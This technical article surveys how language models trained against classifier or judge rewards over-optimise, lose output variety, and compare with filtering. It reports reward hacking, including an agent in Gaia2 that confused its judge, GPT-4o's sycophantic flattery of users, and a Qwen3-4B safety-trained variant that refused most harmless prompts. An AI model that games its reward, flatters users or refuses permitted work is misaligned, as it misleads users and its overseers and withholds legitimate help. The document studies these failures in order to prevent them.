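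On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge often made simple mistakes, such as accepting a response that met only one of two requirements or crediting a point the response never made. A better judge couldn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

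A model doesn't always learn to exploit errors in its reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that always accept certain wrong programs, so the errors can't average out. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tasks by only 0.2. The experiment used small models and 400 training steps, and a longer run might have ended differently.

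### The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

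OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the measures in that trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured what training had already optimised for. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong.

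The case shows the risk of treating approval as quality, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same update without that reward.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The case is strongest for collecting fresh human labels on the current model's text. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record, however complete, looks the same whether the accepted texts are all good or partly bad. No monitor that uses only this record can reliably distinguish the two cases, so some information about quality has to come from outside the record.

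In their digit task, they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training. The correction makes known errors less likely, but leaves out the part of the change that would affect the acceptance rate. The model then got 95.2% of answers right, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 2.2% with no checks. These checks were always right, but human labels are sometimes wrong.

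Developers can also retrain the classifier on the new labels. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, spreading the same total distance over $k$ rounds of retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

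Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on inputs that had fooled it. The average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses they had seen no longer occurred. A new search still found inputs that the improved judge accepted up to 31% of the time, so one round of this fine-tuning isn't enough.

The most useful texts to label are those the classifier accepts, because training reinforces wrong acceptances. With 200 labelled acceptances from each saved version of the model, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 20%.

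A second classifier that never supplies reward can give a warning between rounds of labelling, which rerunning the training classifier can't do. If the training classifier's acceptance rate keeps rising and the second one's doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the first. The second classifier should learn from different labels and preferably start from a different model. Even then, the two may make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak and strong judges they tested made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so agreement between two classifiers is only weak reassurance.

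Ensembles, which combine several classifiers into one reward, have the same problem. Suppose each of three classifiers accepts 90% of good text and 15% of bad text, and a text has to pass all three. If their errors are independent, the ensemble accepts 73% of good text and 0.3% of bad text. If their errors are identical, the ensemble is no better than one classifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine strong judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Smarter ways of combining judges helped in one study and barely helped in another, and neither study tested them in reinforcement learning.

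Early stopping takes little effort, but the classifier's score can't show when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or next to the last checkpoint. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how likely those responses are with and without the rubric. Once this difference stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the method requires written criteria, which a classifier trained only on yes-or-no marks doesn't provide.

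The effect of combining rewards depends on how they are combined. Requiring a text to pass two checks closes loopholes that only one of them has. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to confuse a judge model with its output. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a second check, this one on style. Accepting a text that passes *either* check keeps good text that one of them wrongly rejects, but it also lets through bad text that either wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues combined their checkers this way. With the original judge, they gained 2.3 points over rules alone, but the fine-tuned judge remained exploitable. Adding rewards together carries the risk OpenAI described, that a new term weakens an old one that was preventing a fault.

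The shop would be safer requiring both the classifier's approval and a match between the features named in the description and those detected in the photograph. This would catch many invented features, such as cap sleeves, but not false claims about Thomas Burberry, so people would still have to read some of the accepted descriptions.

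## Why outputs become less varied

Even with a classifier that makes no mistakes, training can lead the model to write the same true, pleasant sentence for every dress in the shop. The classifier gives each copy a 1, so checking texts one at a time doesn't reveal the repetition. Variety can disappear for three reasons, which need different remedies.

### Three causes

Filtering can reduce variety by removing text. If a model has ten equally likely sentences for a dress and the classifier rejects four, six remain. Most of this loss is intended, because the rejected sentences mention cap sleeves or Thomas Burberry. But classifiers also reject some good text, and a strict filter can favour repetition, as CAST's did. Filtering can also increase variety. Suppose one bad sentence makes up half of the output and 100 good ones share the other half equally. Two drafts are identical about 25% of the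 time before filtering, but only 1% of the time once the filter removes the bad sentence.

If a model is fine-tuned only to maximize the yes-or-no reward, that reward favors neither varied nor repetitive outputs. A model that always writes the same accepted sentence gets as much reward as one that writes many different accepted sentences.

Chance then decides which texts remain. Suppose the shop's model can describe a dress with two equally good sentences, A and B, each with a probability of 50%. In every round, a program draws ten sentences, the classifier accepts them all, and training sets each sentence's probability to its share of that batch. A real update moves the probabilities only part of the way. With the decimals of $e$ as random numbers, A's share over six rounds is 50%, 50%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The model then never writes A again, so training can't reward it again. With the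 decimals of $\pi$, both sentences remain after 15 rounds, but A's share is down to 20%.

Averaged over many runs, A's share stays at 50%. Within each run, though, the chance that two draws differ is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/m$ each round, where $m$ is the number of draws. With ten draws, it falls from 50% to 17% after ten rounds and 6% after twenty. Larger batches slow this loss of variety but don't stop it. With 100 draws, the chance is still 41% after twenty rounds.

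Once one sentence is ahead, its lead can grow even without further luck. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the average change when each output has its own logit. For two accepted sentences, their formula becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(1-p)$$

The model draws the more likely sentence more often, so that sentence's logit rises faster. If acceptable sentences A and B start at 30% and 20%, and bad text at 50%, A is 1.5 times as likely as B at first, about 2.2 times when the acceptance rate $p$ reaches 90%, and about 4.8 times at 99%. Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, but with a yes-or-no reward the factor $1-p$ slows it as the model makes fewer mistakes. In this example, reaching 99% takes roughly eight times as long as reaching 90%.

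*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for GRPO with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, sampling noise led the model to favor one, which had nearly all the probability after about 300 steps. The share of correct answers stayed high throughout, so the reward curve did not show the loss of variety.

### What the measures count and miss

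| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Word sequences that an output shares with the model's other outputs | The same idea in different words |
| Distinct n-grams | Different sequences of $n$ words, as a share of all such sequences | Repetition between texts, if the program scores each text separately |
| Entropy | The average of $-\log \pi(s \mid x)$ over the model's outputs | Whether the varied text is any good |
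| Pass@k | Problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct | Whether the correct answers differ |

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give examples of repetition that some of these measures fail to detect. They trained GPT-2 with several methods to write text that a classifier labelled "very positive", then drew 10,000 samples from each model. One model wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" all 10,000 times. The sentence has ten different words, so it gets a perfect distinct-word score, and only a comparison between samples reveals the repetition. A model trained with plain REINFORCE wrote lines such as "High quality performance high quality performance product". The printed examples each occurred only once, so a count of repeated sentences would not have detected the repetition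 within them.

Distinct n-gram scores also tend to be lower for long texts, because common words recur. An adjusted version, called EAD, corrects for length by comparing the number of distinct n-grams with the number expected by chance.

Entropy is high both for a model that writes many good descriptions and for one that writes nonsense. Researchers often average it over single words, and this average can disagree with other measures. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three versions of a model after increasing amounts of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). From the first version to the second, word-level entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184, but the gain from having several attempts at a mathematics problem instead of one rose from 13.7 to 15.3 points. In the third version, entropy fell to 0.024 and the gain fell to 11.2 points.

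To estimate Pass@k for a problem, a program draws $n$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones and calculates

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two out of ten answers to a problem are correct, Pass@5 is 78%, whether those two answers use different methods or are identical. Pass@k is therefore a better measure of how many problems a model can solve than of how varied its solutions are.

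Measured variety also depends on which outputs a researcher compares. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured variety within prompts by sampling 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, and variety across prompts by taking one output per prompt. If the shop's model always writes the same description for a given dress but a different one for each dress, it has no variety within prompts but plenty across them. A stock phrase that appears under every dress lowers variety across prompts.

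### Where the variety went

Khalifa and colleagues made the most relevant comparison for a yes-or-no classifier. They ran 17 experiments with GPT-2, each with one condition on the text. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list, and four required a classifier to accept the text.

REINFORCE soon reached a high acceptance rate, but it moved far from GPT-2 and its output became repetitive. PPO with a KL penalty, the method of Ziegler and colleagues, did better on average but was unstable. In the "very positive" experiment, two sentences made up 80% of PPO's 10,000 samples.

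The researchers' own method trains the model towards the filtered distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}$, in which accepted sentences keep their original proportions. For a sentence $s$ drawn from a policy $q$, the change in the weights is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\pi_0(s)\,C(s)}{q(s)}\,\nabla \log \pi(s)$$

If the model writes an accepted sentence ten times as often as the base model does, each copy gets a tenth of the usual weight. On average, this cancels the effect of how often the model currently writes the sentence, so a sentence that becomes more common by chance no longer gets extra reinforcement. This method had the best variety scores overall and stayed closest to GPT-2, but its average acceptance rate was still below 100% when training stopped at 30,000 steps, and slightly lower than PPO's.

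Kirk and colleagues studied preference training, in which the reward is a score learned from comparisons. They used LLaMA, an early open language model with 7 billion weights, to summarise Reddit posts. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, PPO made outputs for the same prompt much less varied in both wording and meaning. It only slightly reduced variety across different prompts. A third measure of variety, the number of contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

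Kirk and colleagues also ran best-of-16 with the same reward model. Its outputs varied across prompts about as much as the supervised model's, or more, so the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss of variety. They found no clear loss of variety in models trained to follow instructions, but suspected that their measures don't suit long answers.

Later results are less consistent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks how much outputs for the same prompt vary through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage. The table gives the EAD scores, where higher means more variety.

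| Task | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news (XSum) | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Creative writing | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Most of the loss of variety in news summaries occurred during DPO, while all of the loss in creative writing occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. A developer who finds the shop's descriptions monotonous should therefore also test the model as it was before reward-based training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise reports that supervised and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of single words and of whole outputs.

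### Objective or optimisation

Researchers disagree about whether a perfectly trained model would still lack variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often would. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the optimum satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(s_1)}{\pi^*(s_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(s_1)}{\pi_0(s_2)} + \frac{R(s_1)-R(s_2)}{\tau}$$

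With graded rewards, a small difference in reward can produce an enormous difference in probability. If one text's reward is 0.1 higher than another's and $\tau$ is 0.001, the optimum multiplies the first text's probability relative to the second's by $e^{100}$. A yes-or-no reward avoids this because all accepted texts have the same reward, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base model. But if the base model makes one accepted text a thousand times as likely as another, the optimum does too, and changing $\tau$ doesn't alter that ratio.

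Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, consider the filtered distribution a sound target and attribute the loss of variety to the way training approaches it. Maximising a reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the divergence *from the model to the target*. That divergence penalises a model heavily for writing text outside the target, but relatively lightly for leaving out text that belongs to it. Suppose a model always writes the same sentence, which the filtered distribution would produce once in 600,000 draws. The divergence from the model to the target is 13.3, while the divergence from the target to the model is infinite. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, give the same explanation for the collapse they see in GRPO.

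GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this explanation applies when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of the training process from the limits of the model.

One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the training process matters. They rewarded a small language model equally for answering 1 or 2, using various weights on the KL penalty and several random seeds. The optimal model would have kept the base model's proportions of the two answers. In every run except one, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. A run that ended with 2 reversed that preference, which sampling noise can explain but the objective can't.

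The two views are easier to reconcile when we look at how much a collapse lowers the objective. Suppose a prompt has an acceptance rate of 60%, and the model collapses to repeating one sentence with a base probability of one in a million. With $\tau = 0.1$, this lowers the objective by 1.3 reward points compared with the filtered distribution, more than the whole reward for an accepted text. With $\tau = 0.001$, the difference is only 0.013. The varied distribution is still optimal, but its advantage is so small that sampling noise can easily outweigh it. The small penalties that developers often use therefore do little to move the model towards that optimum.

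### Repairs and their price

**A larger KL penalty** is the simplest repair. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty can be split into two parts:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_s \pi(s)\log \pi_0(s)$$

The entropy term $H$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards text to which the base model gives high probability. The optimum gives some probability to every text the base model can write. The paper concludes from this that the fine-tuned model can't collapse, but a text's probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter.

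Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a larger penalty for departing from the starting model preserves variety. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, a larger penalty made the summaries worse and less varied for a given prompt. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because an extremely large penalty would keep the model at its more varied starting point. Kruszewski and colleagues found that a strong penalty helped preserve variety when a model wrote mathematical proofs. Preserving variety this way usually lowers the acceptance rate.

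An entropy bonus rewards randomness directly, but it raises the probability of bad text as well as good. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy while requiring a minimum quality. It reports better variety and quality than ordinary preference training in all of its tests. A developer can also add measures of variety to the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that did this with self-BLEU and a measure of similarity in meaning, so that automated safety tests would cover more cases. The model may learn to exploit these measures, as it can exploit a classifier.

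**Different treatment of accepted and rejected text** limits the bonus to text that deserves it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, change GRPO's advantage for each sampled text to

$$A - \gamma_+ \log \pi(s \mid x) \ \text{ if accepted}, \qquad A + \gamma_- \log \pi(s \mid x) \ \text{ if rejected}$$

Here $\gamma_+$ and $\gamma_-$ are small positive constants. Log-probabilities are negative, so rare accepted texts get the largest bonus and rare rejected texts get the largest extra penalty. With $\gamma_+ = 0.03$, an accepted text with a log-probability of −20 gets a bonus of 0.6, and one with −10 gets 0.3.

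On mathematics tests, differential smoothing scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO on single-attempt accuracy and 0.5 to 6.7 points higher on Pass@64. In a comparison with the untrained model, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher with one attempt but 3.8 points lower with 8,192, while differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher with one attempt and 1.6 points higher with 8,192. The experiments are better evidence than the accompanying theorem, whose printed inequality probably has the wrong sign. As printed, it implies that differential smoothing produces less variety than an entropy bonus, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

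The extra penalty on rare rejected text is the opposite of Feng and colleagues' rule and could worsen the squeezing effect when a program reuses old samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues change only the reward for accepted text. If $z$ is the accepted text in the batch that the base model finds most likely, an accepted text $s$ earns

$$1 + \tau\,\big(\log \pi_0(z \mid x) - \log \pi_0(s \mid x)\big)$$

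At the optimum, all accepted texts become equally likely, because the bonus exactly cancels the base model's preferences. In the experiment with the answers 1 and 2, many runs with the bonus produced both about equally often. On creative questions scored by a reward model, one version gave 4.6 distinct answers, compared with 3.9 for a standard method. Its wording was also more varied, but every kind of training tested, including this one, made the answers less varied in meaning than the untrained model's.

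This repair seems risky with a learned classifier. When the classifier wrongly accepts a strange text, the bonus would be larger the less likely the base model was to write it. For example, invented brand stories were only 2% of the shop's output before training, and each rare one would get a higher reward than a common, correct description.

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the batch with the same outcome. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another, each of the six gets a reward of 1.33 and each of the two gets 4, so each answer receives 8 in total. Compared with GRPO, this reduced the distance from the desired distribution by almost 90% on a two-dimensional grid task and by 29% on a four-dimensional version. The method needs a way to decide when two outputs count as the same. If a program compares shop descriptions word for word, nearly all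 are unique, so every reward grows by the same factor and the method has no effect.

**Matching the filtered distribution** addresses the feedback from popularity without making all accepted texts equally likely. Kruszewski and colleagues generalised the approach of Khalifa and colleagues with a setting $a$ between 0 and 1. Before subtracting a baseline, they weight each sampled text by

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{acc}}(s \mid x)}{\pi(s \mid x)}\right)^{1-a}$$

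Rejected text has a weight of zero. Suppose the model writes one accepted proof a quarter as often as the target would, and a second accepted proof four times as often as the target would. With $a = 0.25$, the first proof gets eight times the weight of the second. With $a = 0.999$, the two weights are almost equal and the method behaves like REINFORCE.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, and tested it on 200 others. The model trained with GRPO did much better than the untrained model on a single attempt, but was no longer ahead when each had 16 attempts. For one problem, it wrote the same proof all 16 times. Training with $a = 0.25$ solved the most problems within 256 attempts and still improved on the untrained model's single-attempt accuracy. The high setting of $a$ was about as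 accurate on a single attempt as ordinary reinforcement learning, but left more of the hard problems unsolved.

A low setting reduces accuracy on each attempt, and the weights can become so large that the researchers had to cap them. The program also has to estimate the base model's acceptance rate for every prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the check could be a concern when the aim is to enforce rules on a model's behaviour. Their evidence comes from one model and one task.

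Two other recent fixes change different parts of training. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model with numbered markers in the prompt, so each number leads to a different kind of good answer.

Khalifa and colleagues also set targets for a model's output as a whole, which cannot be expressed as a yes-or-no judgment of a single text. Only 7.4% of the biographies one model wrote were about women. They set a target of 50%, and the share rose to about 36%. A shop could use the same method to stop half of its descriptions from opening with the same phrase.

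### When less variety is better

A person who asks for the sum of a bill wants the right number every time. Extra randomness can only hurt there, but it can help when a problem has many solutions. Gai and colleagues counted the distinct correct solutions per problem on four tasks and measured how an entropy bonus changed Pass@8:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
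| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number), easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern makes sense. A randomised model finds more solutions when a task has many, and mostly makes more mistakes when a task has few.

Variety also matters more when someone will see or use several outputs, as in brainstorming, drug discovery or searching for a difficult proof. Kirk and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, supervised fine-tuning may suit story writing better than preference training.

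The shop needs only one description per dress, so it can accept less variety among descriptions of the same dress. It should monitor variety across dresses, because customers browse many of them. A fair test compares the self-BLEU of 500 descriptions from the fine-tuned model, one per dress, with that of 500 base-model descriptions that the reward model accepted. Using the base model's unfiltered text would count the removal of invented sleeves as a loss of variety.

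## Filtering, fine-tuning or both

Filtering and fine-tuning with the same classifier have much the same goal, which is to produce the base model's text without the outputs the classifier rejects. They differ in when they require computation, how long readers wait and how easily the developer can make changes later.

| | Filtering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per published text | $1/p$ drafts on average, each with a classifier run | One draft |
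| Fixed cost | The classifier and its labels | The same, plus training runs and people to judge the results |
| Delay | Readers wait for the rejected drafts | None |
| Undoing it | Switch the filter off or move the threshold | Return to the old weights |
| Remaining bad text | What the classifier wrongly accepts | The same, plus some text it would reject |
| Other abilities | Unchanged whenever the first draft passes | May improve or get worse |

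Filtering and fine-tuning both need the classifier, so the resources needed to build it don't affect the comparison. Training it also takes little computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training the reward model for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser, took about 0.01% of the computation used to pre-train the language model.

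Individual rules are also easier to change in a filter. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a classifier that takes a written policy as input and labels text according to it. A developer can change one rule by editing a sentence of the policy, whereas a fine-tuned model has no separate setting for each rule. But anyone who runs an openly released model can leave out the filter, while the effects of fine-tuning are already in the weights.

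### When training pays for itself

Filtering takes $1/p - 1$ extra drafts per published text. Suppose fine-tuning costs as much as $F$ drafts, and the fine-tuned model then needs only one draft per text. Training pays once the shop has published more than

$$N = \frac{F}{1/p - 1} = \frac{F\,p}{1-p}$$

texts. Take a training run of 100 steps with 1,024 descriptions each. Learning from a text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so the whole run costs about as much as 410,000 drafts.

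| Acceptance rate before training | Extra drafts per text | Texts needed for training to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 7.8 million |
| 60% | 0.67 | 610,000 |
| 25% | 3 | 140,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 22,000 |

The formula leaves out the classifier's computation. XFBoost's classifier has the same design as its language model, so classifying a draft takes about as much arithmetic as generating one. Including this computation in both filtering and training lowers the break-even point at 60% to about 220,000 texts.

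Human labour, by contrast, raises the break-even point. If the shop has people judge 1,000 descriptions from each of three candidate models at 10 cents a judgement, it pays $300, seven times the cost of the training run. That would buy 3 million drafts at a hundredth of a cent each, so the break-even at 60% rises to about 5 million texts, again ignoring the classifier's running cost. These prices are invented, but for short texts people will often cost more than computation.

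Training also rarely raises the acceptance rate to 100%. If the rate rises from 60% to 90% and the shop keeps the filter, it saves $1/0.6 - 1/0.9$, or 0.56 drafts per text. Without the filter it saves more, but the classifier would have rejected a tenth of the published descriptions. The shop has to reach the break-even point before it replaces the language model, because a new model needs a new training run.

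CAST gives a rough example. Fine-tuning cut its measured average number of candidates per accepted sentence by 17.2. The first version of the paper by Peng and colleagues describes a single pass over 9,600 labelled sentence pairs, which is equivalent to generating about 29,000 candidates by the same arithmetic. If the labelled pairs are left over from ordinary use, the savings make up for the training after about 1,700 accepted sentences. If the program has to generate them specially, finding the 4,800 accepted pairs at about 20 candidates each takes another 96,000 candidates, and the savings make up for the total after about 7,300 accepted sentences.

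### Direct comparisons

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared filtering with fine-tuning, using the same reward model for both. The reward model gave graded scores learned from comparisons. Both methods started from a model with 175 billion weights that imitated human demonstrators. People preferred answers chosen by best-of-64 filtering to the starting model's answers in 68% of comparisons, and preferred the answers of a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning in 58%. Applying best-of-$n$ to the model trained with reinforcement learning brought little benefit over best-of-$n$ alone.

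Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why filtering did better than reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, a model can visit many more websites and then judge what it found. The reward model had learned mostly from text by the imitating model and its filtered version, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, and it reduces the variety among the attempts a filter chooses from. But reinforcement learning reached the higher peak score in Gao and colleagues' experiments with simulated raters, so the WebGPT result may not carry over to other tasks.

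The lead also required 64 attempts per answer. For a fixed amount of computation, some filtering was better than none, but the most efficient number of attempts rose with the model's size, from 4 for a model with 760 million weights to 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for the largest.

In the line of work that led to XFBoost, only CAST directly compares filtering with fine-tuning, in its appendix. Readers compared stories from the filtered model with unfiltered stories from a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 20 story pairs in which the majority chose each model's story.

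| | Filtered, one character | Fine-tuned, one character | Filtered, two characters | Fine-tuned, two characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more sense | 80 | 15 | 85 | 5 |
| Keeps to one topic | 80 | 10 | 80 | 5 |
| More fluent | 65 | 15 | 95 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model's stories were more repetitive than the filtered ones. One story opens with Bob taking Alice fishing. In the fine-tuned model's continuation, Alice catches ten fish, Bob is pleased that *he* caught ten fish, Alice is pleased to have a good fish, and Bob is glad that he caught ten fish. In the filtered version, Bob fetches another boat and they fish the next day.

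Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 stories. But the fine-tuning may have been too light. The final version of the paper gives almost no detail about the training. If it resembled the single pass in the first version, only around 9% of the fine-tuned model's sentences would have passed CAST's rule, while nearly every sentence in a filtered story passes it. The filtered system also had help from the word-boosting rule. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a model trained until most of its sentences pass.

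Peng and colleagues had also tried the combination in the first version. Readers judging logical sense preferred the fine-tuned model with the filter and without it equally often, in 42.7% of comparisons each. This is hard to reconcile with the filter's large lead in the final version. Differences between the filters may be part of the reason, since the two versions used different models to infer what a sentence implies and the word-boosting rule came later. Repetition, the fine-tuned model's most obvious fault, may also contribute, because a sentence that repeats the previous one easily passes CAST's rule and the filter can't remove it.

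XFBoost found no significant gain in its combined run. But that run combined the fine-tuned model with the word-boosting rule rather than with the classifier filter, so it doesn't answer the question either.

### When one classifier does both jobs

Suppose 600 of the shop's 1,000 drafts are good, and classifier A is right 80% of the time on both good and bad drafts. It accepts 480 good drafts and 80 bad ones, so if the shop uses A as a filter, 14.3% of the drafts it publishes are bad.

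Now the shop fine-tunes the model with A as the reward until A accepts 95% of the drafts. In the best case, fine-tuning doesn't change the share of good drafts among those A accepts or among those it rejects. Then, of 1,000 new drafts, A accepts 814 good and 136 bad ones, and rejects 14 good and 36 bad ones.

After training, the model writes 172 bad drafts, and filtering with A catches 36 of them (21%), compared with 80% on A's original test set. A accepts most of these drafts because training has already stopped the model from writing most of the ones A would reject.

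| Language model | Filter | Bad text published | Drafts per published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 40% | 1 |
| Base model | A | 14.3% | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuned with A | None | 17.2% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned with A | A | 14.3% | 1.05 |
| Fine-tuned with A | B | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Base model | A and B | 4.0% | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned with A | A and B | 4.0% | 1.5 |

Fine-tuning with A and then filtering with A lets through exactly as much bad text as filtering the base model with A. The training only reduces the number of drafts the model has to generate before one passes the filter. If training continues long enough to over-optimise, the combination lets through more bad text than the filter alone.

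Classifier B in the table is as accurate as A, and its mistakes are assumed to be independent of A's, which is optimistic. If B accepted half of the bad texts that A wrongly accepts, instead of a fifth, the fine-tuned model with filter B would publish about 10% bad text. This is still better than 14.3%, so a separate classifier helps even if its mistakes are only partly independent of A's.

Training two classifiers on different labels may not make them different enough. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of their data, to stand in for human judges. It predicted people's preferences well for best-of-$n$, but they recommend using it only where no reinforcement learning has taken place. Splitting the labels also leaves fewer for each classifier, and the reward models of Gao and colleagues learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A team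 with few labels may do better to train one decent classifier, use it only as a filter, and save new labels for a second classifier.

### Qwen3Guard as reward and filter

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team. Generative Qwen3Guard reads a whole response, labels it safe, controversial or unsafe, and detects refusals. Stream Qwen3Guard labels each token as the language model writes it. The researchers used the generative version as a training reward for the small language model Qwen3-4B and the stream version as a live filter with the same model.

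The first reward was yes-or-no. A response earned 1 if the classifier, Qwen3Guard, labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Other judges, including a larger Qwen model, scored the responses in the test, so that a response couldn't score well merely by fooling Qwen3Guard. The table gives percentages for the model without and with written reasoning. GPQA tests scientific knowledge.

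| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, by the larger Qwen model | Refusals | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.5 / 43.8 | 12.9 / 6.5 | 41.7 / 55.9 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 99.7 / 99.7 | 96.6 / 95.2 | 42.0 / 53.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 / 83.4 | 5.3 / 6.2 | 40.8 / 51.2 |
| Live filter, no training | 85.7 / 72.0 | not reported | not reported |

With the yes-or-no reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything, because a refusal is safe and earns the full reward. Many of these refusals were appropriate, since 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts asked for something harmful. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model also refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

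The hybrid reward adds a second reward model that scores helpfulness. An unsafe response receives at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while any other response receives its helpfulness score. The model refused less often than it originally did when responding without reasoning, and about as often when responding with reasoning. It was still far safer than before.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model kept its general abilities, which is mostly fair. Its scores on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, however, its score fell by 4.7 points on GPQA and by 2.1 on AIME 2025. The AIME drop could easily be due to chance, since the test has only 30 problems.

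The live filter holds back 40 tokens at a time. When Stream Qwen3Guard flags something, the system goes back, prompts the model to reflect on the problem and lets it try again, up to five times. Without reasoning, this made the model about as safe as hybrid training did, without changing its weights, but with reasoning it did clearly worse. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 with reasoning, which takes about one and a half to two seconds at 50 tokens per second.

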